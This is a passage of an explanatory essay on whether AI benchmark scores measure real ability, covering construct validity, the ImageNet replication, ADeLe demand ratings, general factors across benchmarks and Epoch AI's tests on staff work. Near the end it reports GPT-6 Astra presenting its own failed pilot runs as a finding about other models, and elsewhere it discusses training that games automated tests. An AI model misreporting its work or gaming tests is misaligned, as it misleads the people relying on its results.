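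where θᵢ is what the model can really do on that question and εᵢ is random noise. The other terms are systematic: s is the effect of the wording, r the effect of settings such as how much randomness goes into each answer, and g the effect of context such as standing instructions. Averaging over many questions removes the noise, but if the settings and instructions stay the same throughout the test, it leaves r and g untouched. A developer can tune both for a particular test, and a user with ordinary settings will not get that part of the score. Wording is a problem for a different reason. Test-makers usually write each question in a single way, so nobody sees how the model would have done with the others.

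### Other tests and the task itself

A test score supports a wider claim if the model does about as well on related problems from other sources, and if its score under one scoring rule helps predict its score under others. The first condition can fail if the model was trained on tasks built like the test's, or if its harness was fitted to one kind of project. The second can fail if the model was trained against a particular grader. In METR's review of AI-written code changes, only the scoring rule changed and the problems stayed the same, yet maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that had passed automatic tests. A developer who rewards a model only for passing such tests may raise its test score without raising the share of its changes that maintainers would accept.

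Conceptualisation depends more on argument than on data. A benchmark is a list of items, whereas programming is an activity that people describe in words, so somebody has to argue that the list captures the essentials of the activity and covers its main varieties, and that the scoring rule reflects how well the activity is done. Test-makers control all of this directly. Developers affect it when they choose which benchmarks to advertise or organise a benchmark themselves.

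A change in training can turn a harmless flaw in a test into a serious one. Suppose a scoring rule ignores whether code is readable. This matters little while models write readable code anyway because they learned from people who did. If later training rewards only passing the tests, readability may get worse without any change in the score. So the same test can be a good stand-in for the task with one generation of models and a poor one with the next.

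### The ImageNet replication

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and for years a contest based on it was the main measure of progress in computer vision. A program had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Because researchers used the same data throughout and kept the methods that did well on it, the independence condition was in doubt.

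In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, collected by the original method, to test whether well-known models would score as well on images their designers could not have adapted them to. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the models did about 11% to 14% worse but ranked in the same order.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were put together. They doubted that years of reuse had overfitted the models to quirks of the old photographs, because the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate models. The designers of those models had more time to learn from the old test set, so overfitting should have made the drop at least as large for the newer models. This is a good argument, but it doesn't completely rule out overfitting. A newer model could be more overfitted and also better at handling unfamiliar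 photographs, and the second effect could hide the first.

Whatever the cause, the rankings carried over to a careful copy of the same test, but the absolute scores didn't. Other studies also found that relative performance carried over. When Kornblith and colleagues tried 16 ImageNet models on different image-classification tasks, the models' ranking barely changed. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known learning algorithms on a different dataset, ImageNot, and the algorithms showed gains similar to those on ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrowed the claim, arguing that ImageNet scores supported conclusions about which methods were better at classifying images, but not about how often a model would be wrong elsewhere.

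An absolute score depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model. If new photographs are harder for every model by about the same amount, all the scores fall but the order stays the same. ImageNet contestants had a common set of training photographs, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data. If one developer trains heavily on tasks like the test's and another doesn't, the first developer's model may score higher on the test and do worse elsewhere. A small open model does outscore Claude Opus 5.5 on SvelteBench. The ImageNet finding that the order holds when scores fall probably applies best to models whose makers have put similar effort into the test.

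Scores can also rank models correctly but misstate how far ahead the best one is. About 20% of ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, but each has only one official label. The contest counted an answer as correct if that label was among a program's five guesses, even if the other four were wrong. When researchers had experts supply several labels for each photograph, the gains from one model to the next shrank. Even a perfectly stable ranking would only help the director choose between vendors; it wouldn't show that the best model can handle the team's bugs.

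Sometimes a ranking is mostly due to chance. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, the entry that best predicted school grades changed more than half the time when the test data were resampled.

The same contest shows that conclusions drawn from failures also depend on certain conditions. The best result for any outcome among the 160 entries was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. This would show that such outcomes can't be predicted only if the entrants had tried enough different methods, with enough data and the right information about each family. The survey covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 recorded features. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make the weaker claim that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor. An evaluator who sees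 every current language model fail a test should be similarly careful, because perhaps no developer has worked on that sort of task yet.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Conceptualisation assumes that words like "programming" and "reasoning" have a clear enough meaning to test. Psychologists call such an ability a construct because nobody can observe it directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers claim it measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity involves.

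Denny Borsboom argues that a test measures reasoning if reasoning exists and differences in it cause differences in scores, much as differences in temperature cause the mercury in a thermometer to rise or fall. Samuel Messick and Kane held instead that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. A coding score might be valid evidence that a model can make small repairs to popular Python projects but poor evidence that it can replace a contractor. Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework takes this second, argument-based approach.

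The oldest account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, defines a construct by its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. Freiesleben illustrates it with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities. The theory puts narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A researcher would build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check how that score correlates with others across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory, and in Freiesleben's example they should be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't fit this pattern, something is wrong with either the tests or the network.

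Freiesleben prefers this account for language models. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, since researchers have traced narrow behaviours such as addition to parts of a neural network but have found nothing comparable for reasoning as a whole. The argument-based account avoids this problem, but it gives researchers little help in deciding what reasoning is, and so what a test of it should include. Networks of relations are also easier to study in models than in people, because running one more benchmark on the same model is fairly simple, while getting the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests is hard.

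Borsboom objected that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that a real common cause would produce correlations, so their absence would count against a test. He adds that their presence at least partly supports using the word. He admits that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, but he would start from it anyway because readers who hear that a model "reasons well" will assume what they would assume about a person.

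Some studies have found language models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In such cases Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark before the theory. This is sensible while benchmarks are so rough, but it seems less safe for AI systems than for people, because designers can strengthen one ability without strengthening those that usually accompany it. An unusual pattern of scores may therefore be accurate.

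### An ability that designers installed

Suppose a developer trains a model on two million number-sequence puzzles, and its score on a sequence test rises from 60% to 95%. The three accounts differ on how to interpret this increase.

On the causal account, it makes no difference that somebody put the ability there on purpose. The test measures whatever the training produced that causes the higher score, whether that is a general method for finding patterns or a large store of remembered ones. Designers sometimes know the cause better than any psychologist could. If they connect a model to a calculator, for instance, they know why its arithmetic improved. With trained abilities they usually don't know the cause, and the account then gives no way to identify it from scores alone.

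On the network account, the evaluator looks at the neighbouring abilities. If the model has not improved at deduction, planning or working memory, its sequence score is no longer a sign of reasoning. But correlations are calculated across many models, and one specially trained model among a hundred would barely change them. The test could therefore look valid in general and still mislead about the model the evaluator is interested in, so the evaluator should compare that model's own scores with the usual pattern. A determined developer could defeat this check too, by training on tests for all the neighbouring abilities. The scores would then rise together, as the theory predicts, even if the model had not improved at anything outside the tests.

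The argument-based account makes the most direct use of what people know about the training. Training on two million similar puzzles barely weakens the claim that the model can continue sequences of that kind, but it removes most of the support for the claim that the model reasons well. Freiesleben treats the accounts as complementary, which seems right for artefacts. A developer can use the network to work out what a word like "reasoning" commits them to, then use the argument to identify which of those commitments the training has put in doubt.

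### Reliable success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin define a capability as reliable success when a model "tries". In their sense, a model tries to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing that thing. This doesn't require the model to have intentions. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling answers.

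One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it would have given the same answer if the first number had been 24, so it was not trying to add. If a model is trying to add, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. An evaluator can ask many questions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and measure how often the rest are correct. The evaluator then repeats the process with other prompts and settings, because doing well with one combination is enough to show that the model can add.

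Design choices can affect how often a model tries a task and how often its attempts succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, and may not change its success rate when it does try. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning, by contrast, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. A memorised answer is no evidence of a general ability, although it can still be enough in a narrow setting. For example, someone who has memorised every vase in an auction house can spot the forgeries there without knowing anything about vases in general.

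One objection is that evaluators can excuse too many failures by saying the model wasn't trying. Suppose a model adds correctly when the question uses a plus sign but goes wrong when it uses the word "sum". Because its answers change with the wording, the behavioural test classes them as non-attempts and the evaluator discards them. A user would call this unreliable addition. If a model counts as trying on only 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 19 of them right, its success rate is 95%, but most users would want to know about the other 980. Harding and Sharadin do warn against relying on a narrow range of attempts, and they allow other tests of trying, including ones that examine the model's internal states. An evaluator who uses their method should at least report how many outputs the test removed.

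The analysis also has difficulty with a model that never tries. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to write hate speech. The model might still be one that would succeed if it tried, in which case the analysis would credit it with an ability that nobody could bring out. Harding and Sharadin discuss this case and suggest amending the analysis to require that the model could produce the result by trying to do something practically available to it, which for a text model means something it has a real chance of doing.

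### How well benchmarks meet the conditions

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 papers from leading conferences, each of which introduced a language-model benchmark. About half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader couldn't tell whether one model's lead was larger than chance would produce. Just 17.1% used random sampling to choose items, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

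Taking questions from convenient sources can weaken a benchmark in ways that are easy to miss. If a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the questions will use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and the scores may not predict performance on awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. Problems arise when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

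These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that Ganhotra complained about.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure general ability, however good the benchmarking practice. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" are also presented as covering more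 than they can, because any dataset is finite and reflects the particular point of view of whoever put it together.

Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats, with no theory of language to guide the choice. ImageNet's makers wanted to map the whole world of objects, but 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more material to such benchmarks would help. They recommend benchmarks for specific tasks, along with other methods such as studying a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

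A test score can support a wider claim even though every dataset is finite. An opinion poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions, and a chemist can learn about copper in general from a few samples. But a poll works because pollsters can sample from a list of voters, and nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. The lack of such a list seems to be the strongest part of the argument. It counts against claims of general ability with no stated range, but much less against claims about a range of tasks described well enough to sample. Most benchmarks advertised as general don't include such a description.

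### Rating what tasks demand

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, describes every task in the same terms. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) begin by criticising average scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics exam, but that figure doesn't show whether it would get a particular question right, even a very easy or very hard one.

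The method has 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each scale has a written guide that describes its levels with examples. A story in which one character moves another's marble while she is away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates the items using the guides, and the researchers check its ratings against human ratings. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 public benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

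It helps to have a separate scale for the amount of work, because a longer exercise can look much harder even when the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple additions right and its mistakes are independent. If an exercise counts as correct only when all ten of its additions are right, the model will pass about 60% of the exercises. Another separate rating records how easily one could guess the answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

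To profile a model, the researchers run it on the rated items and plot its success rate against the demand level on each scale. Each curve gives one ability level, and the 18 levels make up the profile. In a simplified example with four scales, suppose a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The researchers would predict that the model fails, because the item needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. For more accurate predictions, they train a small statistical model, called an assessor, on the demand ratings and the AI model's past results.

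The ADeLe Team measured how well this works for 15 models using AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model got right than to a random item it got wrong. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and a perfect assessor would score 1. On new items from tasks the assessor had seen, the results ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 and averaged about 0.82. On tasks it had not seen, they ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 and averaged about 0.80. Zhou and colleagues report that the method beat assessors without demand ratings, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

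The small loss on unseen tasks is evidence of extrapolation, which few benchmark scores provide. An AUROC of 0.80 still means that the assessor gets about one comparison in five wrong. AUROC also measures only the order of the predictions, so an assessor could score well while being too optimistic about every item. Such an assessor would be good enough for deciding which jobs to give to a model, but not for promising a client that a particular job will succeed. All 15 models came out before the first version of the study appeared in March 2025, and today's models are far more capable.

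The ratings can also help check what other benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the demands of the actual items. The overlap was 40% for SciBench, the highest of the 14, and 0% for nine others, including sets of questions from the SAT and the law-school admission test. A benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if it has enough items at different levels of that ability, so an overlap of 0% doesn't mean that the law-school test requires no logic.

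Different design choices affect different parts of a model's profile. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models built to reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. An evaluator who knew only that a new version was larger would have reason to expect more knowledge, but not necessarily better logic.

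Targeted effort is harder for the method to detect. The scale for unusualness is meant to identify familiar items, which a model may have memorised. But each item has the same rating for every model, including one whose developer trained it on that item. Because the items come from public benchmarks, a developer could raise a model's whole profile by training it on them, and the assessor would then predict success on new tasks that the model might fail.

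## Why scores on different tests rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen benchmarks. Most launches now include a similar table. The tests are meant to measure different things, such as mathematics, programming and understanding video, but a model that does better on one usually does better on most of the others. If a model has improved on forty tests, this pattern suggests that it will also improve on a forty-first. How confidently we can expect that depends on why the first forty scores rose together, and at least two very different explanations fit the same scores.

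### From many scores to one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures how well benchmarks agree using rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if the orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73 across the pairs in a set of more than a dozen benchmarks. It also reports medians of 0.68 and 0.79 for pairs from the same field and pairs from different fields, but is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group. Either way, a coding benchmark agrees with a maths benchmark about as well as it agrees with another coding benchmark.

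Some of this agreement is weak evidence of a general ability. Some pairs of benchmarks share only a handful of models, and models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and a theory of general ability isn't needed to explain why the later model does better at everything.

Principal component analysis looks for the few numbers that best summarise a table of scores. Each model can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The points form a roughly round cloud if the benchmarks are unrelated, and a long, thin one if scores rise together. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on. To calculate the first component, a program rescales the benchmarks so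 that they all have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If one such sum captures most of the variation and all its weights are positive, researchers call it a general factor.

The calculation is easy when every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r. The first component's share of the variance is then

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

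The share of variance explained by the first principal component means little unless the reader knows how many benchmarks were used. With two uncorrelated benchmarks (r = 0), the share is already 50%, while with thirty, a 50% share requires a correlation of about 0.48 between every pair.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for the most difficult research mathematics, so no single subject dominated. Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Burnham estimated them from the scores of the five most similar models. Estimating scores this way may make the benchmarks look more closely related than they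 are, because it assumes that models alike on some tests will be alike on others.

The second component was much smaller, and only borderline when Burnham compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to tests of working with computers and office software, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and advanced maths. Burnham couldn't see what connected these until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic's Claude family, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

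Epoch AI also publishes a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks when Burnham wrote. It works roughly like this:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's index value, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is how steeply scores rise with C. A statistical procedure estimates all of these together from the results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 150 and steepness 0.2 (an invented figure). A model at 150 should score 50% on it, and a model at 160 about 88%.

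Two models with the same index value should therefore do equally well on every benchmark, apart from noise. Real scores fit this pattern closely enough for the index to be useful. But Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very good in its own field, and that developers can raise their models' values by optimising for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

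### One ability or many budgets

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to do unrelated work to improve each of many separate abilities. They do all of that work because customers want models that can do lots of things, so scores on different tests rise together.

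AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

A small example illustrates the contingent explanation, which is easy to underrate. Three developers spend units on three skills that have nothing in common. Developer A spends 1 unit on each skill, B spends 2 and C spends 3, and each unit adds 20 points to the score on that skill's test. Nobody spends anything on a fourth skill, so the scores on it depend on accidents of the training data.

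| Developer | Coding | Maths | Law | Fourth skill if one ability lies behind everything | Fourth skill if nobody paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 11 |

The coding, maths and law scores correlate perfectly, and the first component captures 100% of their variance, so an analyst who saw only those three columns would find a perfect general factor. In a deep world that factor is an ability that also predicts the fourth score, while in a contingent world it is the size of the developer's budget and has zero correlation with the fourth score. More tests of coding, maths and law wouldn't help the analyst tell which world they are in.

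The index can still be a decent guide in the contingent world. A buyer who wants help with contracts can infer that C is probably good at them, because C had the most money and its customers also want help with contracts. This inference fails for work that few customers ask for, which may well include a firm's own unusual procedures.

Several observations would separate the two worlds better than another correlation does:

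- Performance on a skill that no developer has paid for. If it follows the general factor, that is good evidence for the deep explanation.
- What happens when one developer puts a lot of effort into a single skill. In a deep world the model's other scores should rise as well.
- Whether the cost of improvement falls. If abilities share a cause, work on the tenth skill should be cheaper than work on the first, since much of it is already done.

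Developers' spending alone is weak evidence that each ability has to be trained separately. They are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, as one would expect if this were true. But they might also buy that data if it improved every ability.

Burnham treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and its models were unexceptional at advanced maths, which presumably got less attention. The pattern has continued in a later generation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On versions of the index that Epoch AI calculates from a single field's benchmarks, Astra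 scored a record 170 in maths but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. These gaps are real but small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so they suggest that developers can shift a model's relative strengths, but are weaker evidence on whether developers can build each ability independently.

### Why an unusual test is hard to find

Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that none of them has trained on, and checking whether the results correlate with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

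There is also a selection effect. Tests on which the best models do badly attract attention, while researchers may never publish a strange task that models handle well. The unusual tests that become famous are therefore mostly ones that models failed, which makes the link between scores on different tests look more contingent than it is. A failure can also have a mundane cause. A model with poor vision will fail a task that requires reading a tiny diagram, however good its reasoning is.

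Keeping the test secret solves part of this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes puzzles from a game whose name the group has not disclosed. Models have got better at them, although developers probably never trained on that game after pretraining. The article also mentions MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch. Models do nearly as well in programming languages with little training material as in popular ones.

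Both results favour a shared cause over a purely contingent explanation. But a puzzle from an unknown game resembles other puzzles, and a program in a rare language needs much the same design as one in Python, so neither task is very far from what developers pay for. Epoch AI regards the question as open, especially for tasks whose results are hard to check automatically. It also suggests a more specific deep explanation, which is that gains on the index may come largely from models becoming able to reason coherently over longer stretches of text.

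### Spearman and Thomson

Psychologists have argued over the same problem for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, g, to explain it. The observation has held up very well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a review of the debate, reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human data. Spearman thought of g as something like mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed processing speed or a particular brain network.

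Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests accounts for about 55% of the variance, which is well inside the human range.

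In Thomson's account there are many abilities, as in Burnham's contingent world, but tasks overlap in what they need, so improving performance on one partly improves performance on others. A developer who trains a model to keep track of variables in a program may also improve its ability to follow who owes what to whom in a contract. In the toy case, the fourth skill would benefit to the extent that it shared elements with the three funded ones. I expect language models to be closer to this than to either of Burnham's worlds, but correlations can't confirm it, because Thomson's model and Spearman's can produce the same table of scores.

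### Krakauer's shrinking first component

Language models produce a stronger general factor than people do. As Krakauer reports, Ilić and Gignac compared 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it general achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, which covers knowledge and practised skills, from fluid ability, which people use on new kinds of problem, and Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid ability. This fits the contingent view fairly well, since developers use training data to raise achievement.

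Krakauer's own analysis tracks the factor over time, using scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Much of that came from newer models being better at everything, so Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed what was left. The first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, which means that a model that scored above the trend for its release date in maths usually did so in coding as well.

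That rules out the passage of time as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences in budget. A developer with more money than its rivals in a given month could be ahead on every test.

Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and short programming problems:

| Released | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
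|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks all the laboratories used the same approach until early 2024, training ever larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and others tuned theirs for code. If he is right, the general factor arose partly because the laboratories all made the same design choices, which would favour the contingent explanation.

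The samples are too small to support much of this. With four models and four tests, the first component must account for at least a third of the variance, even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer checked the larger groups by shuffling the scores 10,000 times, and even with eight models, shuffled scores gave a first component above 61% one time in twenty. He could not run the check on the last group, and no second component passed it in any group. He calls the two-factor pattern in the newest models descriptive, which is fair. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on groups of eight and seven models, and the shuffling test shows that each group has a general factor but does not test whether one factor is weaker than the other.

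Correlations between tests can also fall because the tests have become too easy, even if no model has specialised. Suppose models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Any two tests will then correlate at about 0.92. If all the models score near the top of the scale, and the standard deviation of their true scores shrinks to 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.5. The share of variance explained by the first component of four such tests falls from about 94% to 63%. Krakauer notes that benchmarks lose their ability to separate models once scores pass about 90%, and several of his benchmarks had reached that point.

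He also finds that once he removes the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He reads this as a sign of trade-offs, in which getting better at one thing makes a model worse at another. But the arithmetic nearly guarantees an average of about −0.25. When a first component weights five tests equally, as this one almost does, what remains of each model's scores must add up to zero, so if one remainder is high, others have to be low. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition maths stays positively related to hard science questions (0.59), and school maths to short programs (0.53), which suggests some narrower abilities below the general factor, though again from only 19 models.

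### The missing population

Psychologists studying intelligence can sample people whom nobody designed to do well on the tests, an advantage that AI researchers cannot gain by adding benchmarks. Krakauer describes language models as an "engineered trajectory", with each release meant to improve on the one before. Of the 39 models in his sample, 11 came from Anthropic and 10 from OpenAI. Successive versions from one company often share data, methods and staff, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Even models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and all the companies can see the benchmarks.

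It isn't even clear whether the population would include every model on the market, every version that a laboratory trained and discarded, or every model that somebody could build with current methods. This matters because a general factor describes differences among the members of a group. Adding a hundred small, weak models to the table would spread out the scores and strengthen the first component without changing the models already there. Adding people could weaken that component, since most people find simple visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many language models have shown the opposite pattern.

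So a first component of 90% is not a fact about any particular model. It doesn't say that GPT-5, say, is 90% general.

Generality can be defined for one system on its own, if there is a scale of task difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. The area under this curve, Ψ, measures how far up the scale the system gets. Its spread is

S = √(2∫hψ(h)dh − Ψ²)

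and its generality is 1/S. A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero, and so the highest possible generality. Imagine one system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and another that solves half the tasks at every level from 0 to 8. Both have an area of 4. The first has a spread of 0 and the second a spread of 4, because it fails some very easy tasks while solving some very hard ones. A weak system can be perfectly general on this definition, and a strong one can be patchy.

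This definition removes the need for a population of models, provided that difficulty isn't defined by how other models perform. If "difficult" means that most other models fail, the result depends on which other models there are. Ratings based on the tasks themselves, like ADeLe's, avoid that. Evaluators still need to sample tasks widely. In the toy case, an evaluator who measured only coding, maths and law could find all three developers' models perfectly general and still know nothing about the fourth skill.

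### Separating ability from size

Models differ in size, which affects almost every score. Text prediction improves in a regular way as networks get larger and train on more text, and most abilities improve with it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in studies like Ilić and Gignac's is largely a proxy for model size.

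Across a whole school, children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children are taller and know more words. Among ten-year-olds, height is a poor predictor of vocabulary. If benchmark scores follow the same pattern, a coding score may help predict a law score mainly because larger models tend to do better on both tests, and it will help much less when a buyer is choosing between models of the same size.

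Kearns's structured capabilities model combines two older methods. Factor models, from psychology, treat scores as imperfect signs of hidden abilities but leave out the size of the AI model. Scaling laws, from computer science, predict performance from size, but the versions Kearns examines don't account for measurement error. In his model, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. He fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public collection, and the dominant factor disappeared. The model fitted better than the usual factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. Its ability estimates also predicted benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

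This counts against the strict deep explanation, in which one hidden ability alone makes scores rise together, but it doesn't support the strict contingent explanation either. A developer who pays for a larger network improves many skills at once, so size is a shared cause, even if it isn't an ability. If every skill were separate, one also wouldn't expect estimates to carry over to new benchmarks.

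The method will be hard to use on the leading models, because companies often keep model sizes secret. Krakauer could find the size of only 13 of his 39 models. Size is also only one of the things developers choose, and two models of the same size can be trained very differently.

### The index and real work

Epoch AI has since compared its index with how well models do its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standard they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models also had similar index scores, so the result of this round is what we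 would expect if models had a single general ability.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest index values. Both explanations are consistent with this result. The single ability may still be too low, or developers may not have paid for the skills this work needs.

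A large gap on such tasks between two models that tie on the index would count against the deep explanation, but it could have other causes. Suppose one model scored 60% and the other 80%. One possible cause is a small error in the index values. On a test as steep as the invented one above, a true difference of about 5 index points would produce that gap. Index values change as Epoch AI adds data. Lee gave Fable 5.1 a value of 164, while Mantell and Stewart gave it 166. Chance could also contribute to the gap if there were few tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, and a gap of 20 points would be only a little over two standard errors from zero.

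In the October round, models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, put far too much into it. A developer can train a model on coding by running tests automatically, but no program reliably detects a cluttered chart or a misread experiment. If models improve mostly where automatic grading is possible, that favours the contingent explanation. But judgement may just be harder, in which case a more able model would acquire it without separate investment.

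Epoch AI's choice of tasks also affects the results. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what people still need to do, but it keeps the successes out of the average, much as the search for unusual tests does.

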